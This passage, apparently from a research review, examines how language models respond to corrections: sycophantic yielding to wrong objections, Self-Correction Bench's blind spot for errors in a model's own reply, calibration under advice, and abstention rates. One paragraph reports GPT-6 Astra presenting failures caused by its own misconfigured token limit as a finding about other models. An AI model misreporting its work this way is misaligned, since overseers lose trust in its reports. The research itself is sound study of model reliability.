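Adding a correct explanation to the note raised the repair rate to 71.4%, so the model still responded to reasons. But it also responded to false explanations. With its own correct reasoning in the prompt, the model gave up 20.5% of its right answers after a wrong note with an explanation, compared with 1.9% after a wrong note without one. Citations may add to this risk. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found in *SycEval* that objections with citations caused the most changes from right to wrong, while simple objections caused the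 most from wrong to right.

A reply that recalculates the answer is better evidence of skill than one that just adopts the user's suggestion. Huang and Zhang asked models to trace a short program and say whether a number ended above a threshold. Without an objection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies. After most of the politely worded objections, it did so in 70% to 91%, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite answer, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

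Sonnet 4.6 also corrected itself after a mild objection that named no answer, so Tran's results for factual recall don't carry over to problems a model can work through. (The question had only two possible answers, though, so any objection pointed to the other one.)

Hussain and Nielbo found a similar limit. On MMLU subjects where models could reliably work out the answer, reasoning before responding raised the share of correct suggestions they accepted by 9.6 percentage points and the share of their own right answers they kept by 7.2 points. On factual recall, reasoning improved one of these rates but worsened the other.

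A model's explanation of why it changed its answer is less useful. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), simple correct hints raised accuracy, but models often acknowledged them in fewer than 10% of their replies.

### Questions that depend on the answer

The user can test whether a model uses a supplied answer or only repeats it by asking a follow-up question that depends on the correction. For example, after the model accepts that "seventeen" has four e's, the user can ask how many of its letters are not e. The word has nine letters, so the correct answer is five. A model still relying on its old count of three would say six, and one that merely repeats the supplied number would say four.

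The model might also reach five by counting the other letters directly, so the experimenter should first check that it gets this question wrong without the correction. A wrong hint provides another check, because a model told that there are five e's would say that four letters are not e if it used the suggestion consistently.

A model that passes the test can use the answer the user supplied, but it may not have recognised that the answer was right, because a compliant model can also reason correctly from a false answer.

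Researchers who change individual facts in models have run many such tests. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced questions whose answers should change when a related fact does, and found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), performance falls as questions require more reasoning steps from the changed fact. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) describes "over-ripple" errors, in which a model also gives the new answer to related questions, as the model that answers four does here.

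Longer replies can mix corrected and uncorrected claims. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), correct background information removed a false claim about arrests from all 12 answers by models trained on false statements, but three answers still gave the wrong number of charges. To measure this, *From Architecture to Output* describes replacing the first error in a reply with either the right answer or a different wrong one, letting the model continue, and counting the later errors.

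### Hints of rising strength

A user can also give increasingly specific hints instead of the answer. If the model undercounts the e's in "seventeen", the user might say first that the count is too low, then that the mistake is in the last four letters, and then that "teen" has two e's. A model that finds the answer after the first hint was missing less than one that needs all three.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested graded hints on mathematics and other hard questions. They took a worked solution, reworded it to leave out the final answer, and showed the model a fraction H of it. In one version the model saw the beginning of the solution, and in the other it saw randomly chosen words from all of it. Accuracy rose smoothly with H. The random words helped steadily, while the beginning helped little until the model had seen most of the solution.

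In its simplest form, their formula for accuracy is:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aC + bH + c)))

C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. A stronger hint can therefore make up for a weaker model. In one family of models, accuracy on school mathematics without hints stayed near zero until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. Models given half the words of the solution as a hint scored above 7% with about a thousandth of that training computation. Success after a strong hint is therefore weak evidence that the model already had the skill.

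A smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual questions. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B hints of every length on 100 problems, with 100 attempts at each length. On most problems, accuracy stayed near zero until the hint reached a critical length and then rose quickly to nearly 100%. This length measures how much help the model needs on each problem.

In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), a Mistral model received up to five hints on mathematics problems in several languages. It usually needed about two, but in Telugu the hints brought no improvement, probably because the model barely knew the language. If a model lacks the knowledge it needs, repeated hints should fail in this way.

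Graded hints need their own controls. A hint may give away the answer by accident, so *HintEval* (2025), a software toolkit for creating and assessing hints, includes a measure of answer leakage. A model may also respond to the extra conversational turns rather than the information in them. To check this, in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced some clues in a guessing game with empty exchanges, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes."

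Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the model hints with the question, before it had answered. Repeating the test after a wrong answer would show how much more help the model needs because of that answer. Suppose a model usually solves a problem after seeing 30% of the solution in a fresh conversation, but needs 70% once its own wrong answer is in the prompt. It can solve the problem with modest help, so something about the earlier answer must account for the difference. If it needs 70% in both cases, a knowledge gap is the likelier explanation.

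## Does the model correct the same error when someone else made it?

Ni found that a correct note fixed far fewer errors when the prompt also contained the model's own wrong reasoning. But taking out that reasoning removes both the error and the sign that the model made it, so the attribution test keeps the error in the prompt and changes only who appears to have written it.

### How the test works

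The experimenter writes the same error into two copies of a conversation. In one, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's reply already begins "The answer is 3." The model then continues from those words as if it had written them. In the other, the user asks the question and adds "The answer is 3", and the model replies in a new turn. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, revised 2026), the model ended its reply without a correction when the error was in its own turn, but objected and gave the right answer, 2, when the error was in the user's.

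A model that corrects the user's error evidently knows enough to correct its own, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of replies that reach the right final answer despite the error. A blind spot of 0 means that the model corrects both versions equally often, and 1 means that it corrects only the user's. (If the model never corrects the user's version, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.)

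On school mathematics problems, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − 0.655 / 0.974 ≈ 0.33

### What *Self-Correction Bench* found

The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- SCLI5, or "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed.
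- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into the worked solution to each.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that a language model really made.

Tsui tested fourteen open-weight models that do not reason at length before replying. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows average accuracy and the effect of adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

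| Dataset | Error in the model's reply | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The trivial questions are the most informative, because a model that can solve mathematics problems presumably knows the alphabet. Yet Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each corrected only one of the 286 errors in their own replies. Other models did much better, and Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6%.

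Two closed models also had blind spots, averaging 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's blind spot was largest on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. Most closed models can't be tested this way because their developers don't let users write the start of a reply.

Models that reason before answering had small blind spots, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's. The 64.5% average is therefore weak evidence about newer models of that kind.

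Allowing longer replies did little to help the model correct its own errors. On PRM800K-SC, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on user errors from 78% to 94%, but its accuracy on errors in its own reply rose only from 48% to 51%. A higher limit has no effect when a model ends its reply after the error.

### What the ratio leaves out

A large blind spot does not mean that the model could have corrected most of the errors it left uncorrected. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89%, but it corrected only 18.1% of the errors when the user appeared to have made them, compared with 2.0% when they were in its own reply.

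Out of 100 errors, then, it left 98 uncorrected in its own reply, and the comparison shows that it could have corrected only about 16 of those. A more useful figure for sorting failures by cause is the share of uncorrected errors that ignorance can't explain:

minimum share = (accuracy on user errors − accuracy on own errors) / (1 − accuracy on own errors)

| Model and dataset | Blind spot | Minimum share that ignorance can't explain |
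|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRM800K-SC | 89% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GSM8K-SC | 33% | 92% |

Llama has a larger blind spot than Sonnet 4, but knowledge gaps could explain most of Llama's failures and almost none of Sonnet 4's.

These shares are minimums because a model can fail to correct a user's error even when it has the knowledge to do so. On the trivial questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected only 68% of the user's errors. It may have deferred to the user, or the wrong answer in the prompt may have misled it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, wrong answers in the prompt misled models even when the answers came from another model.

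### What makes models correct themselves

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. On the same datasets, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8% with "Wait", slightly above the 84.3% it reached in reasoning mode.

The models could therefore correct most of these errors once prompted to recheck. But every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make the models change right answers.

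Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in post-training. In five datasets for models that do not reason at length, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model's accuracy on mathematical errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3% on GSM8K-SC. So the training probably taught it a habit of checking rather than new mathematics.

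Part of the 76.0% comes from the model getting worse at correcting users. Its accuracy on user errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K-SC and from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial questions. The blind spot is measured relative to this accuracy, so it shrinks when the accuracy falls. If accuracy on user errors had stayed the same, the GSM8K-SC blind spot would still have fallen by a large amount, from 97% to 44% instead of 35%.

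If Tsui is right about the cause, the blind spot exists because the models never learned in training to reconsider an answer they had already given. This differs from trained stubbornness, in which they would have learned to defend the answer against someone who objects.

**Steering.** Tsui also looked for the difference inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the difference between them. This gave a "conversational-role direction" that separates the model's text from the user's. Subtracting it while the model processed an error in its own reply should make the activations more like those for a user's error.

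In Llama, this raised accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Accuracy on user errors was 65.2%, so this closed only part of the gap. A larger change raised accuracy further on GSM8K-SC but lowered it on the trivial questions, and Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the error. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so "Wait" must work in some other way.

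The direction may not represent authorship. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, but when the error is in the model's own reply, it continues that reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this difference from authorship. A model may be more likely to check an answer when it starts a reply, whoever wrote the answer.

### Errors the models really made

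The 64.5% figure comes from errors that the experimenters had GPT-4.1 insert into solutions, and these may be easier to correct than a model's own. A model may spot an inserted mistake when it can solve the problem, but its own mistakes occur mostly on problems it finds hard.

Tsui therefore collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made, and showed each model its own errors as part of a user's message. The relevant result is how many errors the models corrected when a user seemed to have made them. The blind-spot formula isn't useful here, because the models had by definition left all of these errors uncorrected in their own output.

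| Model | Source of errors | Number of errors | Corrected when shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Facts (RewardBench 2) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts (RewardBench 2) | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 138 | 4.3% |

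On ProcessBench, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors. On the planted errors in GSM8K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5%. Difficulty explains some of the gap, since the ProcessBench figures rise to between 10.5% and 12.5% without the two sources of olympiad-level problems.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to catch. Even that bound is slightly too high, because a model that solves a problem again can get the right answer by luck. The 5.3% for Qwen2.5-7B represents only about four errors, and its margin of error extends almost to zero. Giving the models the same questions with no answer attached would show how many they solve just by trying again.

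About nine in ten of the models' own errors could therefore still come from a knowledge gap. They could equally come from a false belief held with high confidence, since a model with such a belief would also accept the wrong answer from a user. *Self-Correction Bench* reports no comparable figures for larger models, which may be able to recognise more of their errors.

### A mathematical explanation of the blind spot

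*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, July 2026) proposes that the blind spot depends on whether small disturbances in a model's activations grow or fade as the model generates text.

At each step t, a matrix J describes how a small change in the previous activations affects the current ones. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect over a whole reply of T steps:

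F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. When F is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out if ρ is below 1; otherwise, some persist or grow. Petrova and Vejsiu state that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an error then carries forward and makes its own continuation look likely.

The reported values of ρ are 1.31 and 1.22 for two models with blind spots of more than 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots of less than 10%. If other researchers confirmed this pattern, ρ could help predict which models will miss their own errors. Four models are too few to establish the pattern, and the two pairs also differ in training.

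The proof assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because it treats a user's error as fixed text but the model's own error as a disturbance in the activations. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text written by the experimenter, so this difference doesn't exist.

The explanation of "Wait" has a further problem. Petrova and Vejsiu say that a word prompts a correction when its relative effect on the activations, κ, exceeds a threshold:

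κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

They estimate κ at 0.243 for "Wait" and use ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.05 / 1.95 ≈ 0.026. But by their theorem, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. For a model that does have one, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work, and they concede that the threshold is "vacuous" there. In their proof, they also derive the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold, then reverse it with a brief verbal argument.

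The reported measurements are also inconsistent. The paper gives a blind spot of 64.5% across its four language models before any intervention, but the separate figures for those models average 36%. It also reports that its predictions match the measured rates to within 3.2%, but that figure describes a line fitted to those rates. The theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists.

Tsui's results give another reason for doubt, because a single value of ρ for each model can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B had a blind spot of 18% on the trivial questions but 79% on GSM8K-SC.

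### Do models favour their own work?

Language models can favour their own work when grading, which is known as self-preference bias. In a study of 20 models, Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models did not show less of this bias and sometimes showed more, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

A bias of this kind could lead a model to reject a valid correction, but comparing two pieces of work doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the texts also differ in content and style. A model may rate its own chart higher because it can't identify why the other one is better, which is a knowledge gap, or because it favors that style regardless of author. To isolate authorship, an experimenter would keep both texts the same and swap the names attached to them.

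*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models and set the models' token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experiment on authorship could ask GPT-6 Astra to review this write-up, presented either as its own work or as a colleague's. If it spotted the flaw only in the version under a colleague's name, a lack of expertise would not explain the mistake.

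### From unprompted correction to rejected corrections

Tsui's experiment measures whether a model corrects an error without being told that the answer is wrong. A model that fails this test may still concede as soon as a user objects. This is quite likely, because the single word "Wait" was enough to make most models reconsider.

To test how models respond to a correction, both versions have to include the same valid one. The wrong answer should also stay in the same place, so that the model starts a new reply either way. One method is to leave the wrong answer in the model's previous turn and change only what the user says about it. In one version, the user writes "Your answer is wrong, because 1 + 1 is 2." In the other, the user first explains that a different model wrote that reply, then gives the same reason. It is better to attribute the error to a third party than to the user, because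 a sycophantic model might agree with a user who takes back a claim.

| Correction of its own answer | Same correction of another model's answer | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Accepts | Trained stubbornness, or some other attachment to its own answers |
| Rejects | Rejects | Knowledge gap, or high confidence in the answer whoever gave it |
| Accepts | Rejects | Sycophancy about its own work, or distrust of criticism of others |
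| Accepts | Accepts | No resistance, though the model may accept any criticism |

The experimenter would also need to object to right answers in the same two ways, to check whether the model accepts any criticism. As a related control, the experimenter could hide the model's first answer to see what it concludes when it has no answer to defend.

The test should include errors the model made itself. With planted errors, a model may detect that it would never have written the answer and drop it easily when someone objects, so the test could miss the resistance that users encounter.

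## Is the model too sure of its first answer?

A model that rejects a correction whether the error was its own or someone else's may be very sure the answer is right. Whether it is too sure depends on how often such answers are right and how reliable the person correcting it is.

### When disagreement should change an answer

Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions, gives every answer a probability of 90%, and gets 900 right. A second source, which is right 70% of the time, answers the same questions. It disagrees with 270 of the model's right answers (30%) and 70 of its wrong ones (70%). When the two disagree, the model is therefore right in 270 cases out of 340, or 79%. Bayes' rule gives the same result for a single question:

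odds that the first answer is right = (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 3.86, or about 79%

The model should keep its answer every time. It will reject 70 valid corrections by doing so, but it would lose 270 right answers by switching.

Now suppose that the model still gives every answer 90% but gets only 600 right. The source disagrees with 180 right answers and 280 wrong ones, so the model is right in 180 cases out of 460:

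odds that the first answer is right = (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 0.64, or about 39%

The model should now switch. But if it starts from 90%, it will end up at 79% again and keep its answer. It updates correctly in both cases, and only its starting confidence is wrong.

With two options, the rule means keeping an answer if it is more likely to be right than the source is. This assumes that the model and the source make mistakes independently. In the first example, they would both be wrong on about 30 questions by chance. If they shared 50 mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same material, the model would be right in 250 of 300 disagreements, or 83%.

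In the first example, an experimenter who looked only at the 70 rejected corrections would find 70 wrong answers, each given with 90% confidence, and might conclude that the model was badly overconfident even though it was perfectly calibrated. A calibration check has to include the right answers that the model gave with the same confidence.

### Three faults behind the same refusal

The table shows how each of three faults can lead a model to keep an answer it should give up. Answers of this kind are right 60% of the time and the source is right 70%, so the model should switch.

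| Fault | Starting confidence | Reliability the model assumes for the source | Confidence after the objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 39% | Switches |
| Wrong starting confidence | 90% | 70% | 79% | Keeps |
| Wrong weight on the correction | 60% | 55% | 55% | Keeps |
| Answer does not follow confidence | 60% | 70% | 39% | Keeps |

Here, miscalibrated confidence means a wrong starting confidence. Trained stubbornness could produce either of the other two faults, since training might teach a model to discount whatever users say or to repeat its answer regardless of the probability it now assigns to that answer.

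To tell the faults apart, an experimenter needs to know the model's confidence before and after the objection, its record on similar questions, and roughly how reliable the objection is. The experimenter can establish that reliability by telling the model how often the source is right.

### How to measure confidence

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If half the answers have 90% confidence, the other half have 60%, and both halves are right 60% of the time, the error is (0.30 + 0) / 2 = 0.15.

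A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 75% confidence and was right 75% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but an AUROC of 0.5. It would also keep every answer when contradicted by a source that was right 70% of the time.

**Token probability.** When the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter is easy to read and requires no extra question. The raw figures are often much too extreme. For Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the logits by 3.3 to bring confidence close to accuracy. With two options, this turns odds of 99 to 1 into odds of about 4 to 1:

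99^(1/3.3) ≈ 4, so 99% becomes about 80%

The right divisor also varies with the questions. For GPT-4o, it was 3.5 on one set and 4.1 on another. Confidence is harder to measure in open answers because the probability is split among wordings such as "four" and "4". An average over a long reply is also a poor measure, which may be why the early version of *Feedback Friction* found no link between confidence and failed repair. If the model reasons before answering, the final letter may be nearly certain just because the model has already named it in its reasoning. Developers of closed models often don't provide these probabilities.

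Resampling a model estimates an answer's probability from the share of samples that agree. But as MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out, this agreement measures the model's confidence in itself, and a model can be consistently wrong.

**Stated confidence.** When asked how likely their answers are to be right, models tend to give a percentage that is too high. Sun, Li and colleagues (*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, 2025) gave five models reasoning problems with known answers, and all five overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Haiku were overconfident whenever they predicted their own performance, but Claude Sonnet was underconfident.

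Stated confidence also responds to the wrong things. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that asking a model to answer as an expert or a layman, or as a person of a certain race or age, changed its confidence estimates in line with stereotypes. The estimates also changed too little with task difficulty, so models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones.

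Facing an opponent doesn't necessarily correct a model's confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 three-round debates between pairs of models drawn from a group of ten. After each round, both models privately rated their chances of winning. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to 100%, and overconfidence can be detected without an answer key. If both models rate their chances at 75%, for example, their combined rating is 50 points too high.

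**P(True).** The model may be biased towards "yes" for every answer it judges, so its scores for the original and corrected answers need not add up to 100%. Comparing the two scores is therefore more useful than looking at either alone. The experimenter also shouldn't tell the model that it wrote the first answer, because that alone can raise its confidence in the answer, as the next experiment shows.

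### An experiment with advice of known accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models directly with the Bayesian standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. In their main tests, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, choosing each time between the true latitude and one 50% higher or lower. It got about three-quarters right.

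After the model had answered, a second message gave it advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. The experimenters varied three things:

- The conversation showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- The adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer replaced with "xx".
- The message said that the adviser was right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time.

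That makes 36 versions of the second message, and the experimenters tested the model on every question with each version. The adviser was fictional. Experimenters can't hide a first answer from people, who remember what they said. With the model, they could record its confidence in its first answer and then have it decide again with that answer hidden.

Before the main experiment, they rescaled the token probabilities using 40,000 other questions. The rescaled figures had an expected calibration error of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88. They then calculated how confident an ideal observer would be in the first answer, given the model's rescaled confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The rescaling corrects much of the error in the model's initial confidence, so comparing the model with the ideal observer mainly tests how the model responded to the advice.

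The table shows the model's final confidence in its first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the ideal confidence. A positive number means the model was too sure.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its own answer made the model more confident in it and less likely to change it, even though the answer contained no new information. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible. Every change to a visible answer followed advice that disagreed with it. When the advice disagreed, the model changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones.

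The averages imply that, with the answer hidden, the model changed about 12% of its answers even when the adviser gave no advice. This is probably because the experimenters sampled the replies and worded the second prompt differently.

### How a model can be both stubborn and too easily swayed

The model gave far too much weight to contrary advice when its own answer was hidden. An ideal observer would switch whenever the adviser's accuracy exceeded its own confidence. In a larger run of 10,000 questions per version, Kumaran and colleagues found the confidence level above which the model kept its answer more than half the time.

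| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal observer keeps answers above | Model mostly kept answers above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet the model usually followed such an adviser unless its confidence in its own answer was above 77%. Overall, contrary advice lowered the model's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have. When the model could see its first answer, the ratio was still 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing it. Agreeing advice raised confidence by about the right amount, with a ratio of 1.1.

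A rough calculation with these averages shows how both biases can occur at once. If the model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the ideal observer would lower its confidence by 19 points, to 56%, and keep the answer.

answer hidden: 75 − (2.58 × 19) ≈ 26%, so the model switches

answer shown: 75 − (2.0 × 19) + 21 = 58%, so the model keeps its answer

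When the model can see its own answer, it overreacts to the advice but is also overconfident in that answer. The two errors nearly cancel, so it ends up close to the ideal figure. Without the extra confidence, the same advice would have changed its answer.

Part of the difference between the effects of disagreement and agreement comes from the scale, because a model that is 75% sure can rise by only 25 points but can fall by 75. If the model raised the adviser's 7-to-3 odds to the power 2.5, whichever answer the adviser gave, disagreement would lower its confidence by 2.6 times the proper amount and agreement would raise it by 1.7 times. The observed ratio for agreement was 1.1, so a real asymmetry seems to remain.

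Other models showed the same two biases in different proportions.

| Model | Changed after disagreement, answer hidden | Changed after disagreement, answer shown | Final confidence minus ideal, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available |

In an ordinary conversation the model can see its earlier answer, so the last two columns are the relevant ones. On average, after disagreement, one model had a small net excess of confidence, another had almost none, and GPT-4o gave way much too readily. But when the adviser gave no answer, seeing its own earlier answer made GPT-4o much less likely to change it, with the rate falling from 35.2% to 0.7%.

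A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). It evidently couldn't use the advice at all, and counting refused corrections would not have revealed this lack of skill.

Kumaran and colleagues do not measure how often valid corrections fail, because they count changes of mind without separating those that fixed a wrong answer from those that abandoned a right one. Messages that disagreed with the model always named the other option, so for Gemma 3 12B they were right on only about a quarter of the questions, regardless of the accuracy stated in the message. The messages also contained no reasons or evidence.

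### Why seeing its own answer makes the model more confident

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the boost. One was that the model might have been copying its old answer without rereading the question. To test this, they asked it which of two numbers was even, and in one version replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own right ones, so it must have been reading the question. This rules out blind copying on questions the model finds trivial, but on a question about an obscure city, it has much less knowledge to weigh against the answer it is shown.

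The old answer might also have an advantage because it is in the conversation, while the facts needed to check it are in the model's weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its answers much less often when it could see those answers (17.2%) than when it could not (33.2%).

Finally, they told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is an attribution test in which an adviser may object, and Gemma starts a new reply in both versions, so the test avoids a weakness of Tsui's design. But the message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to trust that answer less. Repeating the test with the same stated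 accuracy for both models would remove that difference.

No single explanation clearly fits the boost. It makes the final confidence too high, as miscalibration would, but it depends on who wrote the answer, which suggests that the model is biased toward its own answers. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the boost to a drive for self-consistency, and suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too sensitive to disagreement. They did not compare models before and after such training, so the experiment can't show whether training produced either bias.

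### Does the answer follow the confidence?

The advice experiment measured a model's confidence by the probability of the answer letter. Because a model nearly always writes the letter it gives the higher probability, the experiment could not detect an answer that conflicts with the model's confidence. Detecting one requires a separate measure of confidence, or a choice other than the answer itself.

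Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, recorded GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. The model answered 63.7% of the questions correctly the first time. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6%, and more often when its earlier confidence was low. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

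Confidence predicted these choices far better than question difficulty did, though still only loosely. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it still answered, only about five points better than before. Its rescaled token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so answering only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident should have raised accuracy above 90% (about 94% if the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width). These probabilities therefore contained information about the model's accuracy that it mostly didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

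The wording of the instructions could also break the link between a model's confidence and whether it abstained. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to abstain below a stated level of confidence, it rarely did so until that level reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of the instruction, it abstained on more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions even when the prompt invited it to, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. A model can evidently keep answering for reasons unrelated to its confidence.

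The researchers also shifted Gemma's activations along the direction that separated high from low confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is weaker evidence that confidence affects abstention than the size of the drop suggests, because they defined the direction by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option. The push was therefore partly a push towards or away from abstaining.

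Tran found that measures of confidence can disagree within one conversation, and another result bears on which measure to use. In a separate conversation, the models saw their own answers and rated their confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict abstention even when the analysis already included token probability. The best measure for judging whether a model's confidence is justified may therefore not be the best for explaining the model's behavior.

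No one in these tests objected to the model's answers. To look for the same fault when a model rejects a correction, an experimenter could describe the disagreement in a new conversation, including how reliable each side is, and ask the model which answer is more likely to be right. If the model picks the corrected answer there but kept its own in the original conversation, its original reply did not follow its judgement of the evidence.

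### How often do the leading models guess?

The nearest public figures for the leading models of late 2026 come from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions and allows the model to decline. The benchmark's hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

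In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

The benchmark's overall score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero. This makes it possible to estimate how many of the questions each model got right, got wrong or refused to answer.

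| Model | Right | Wrong | Other, mainly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
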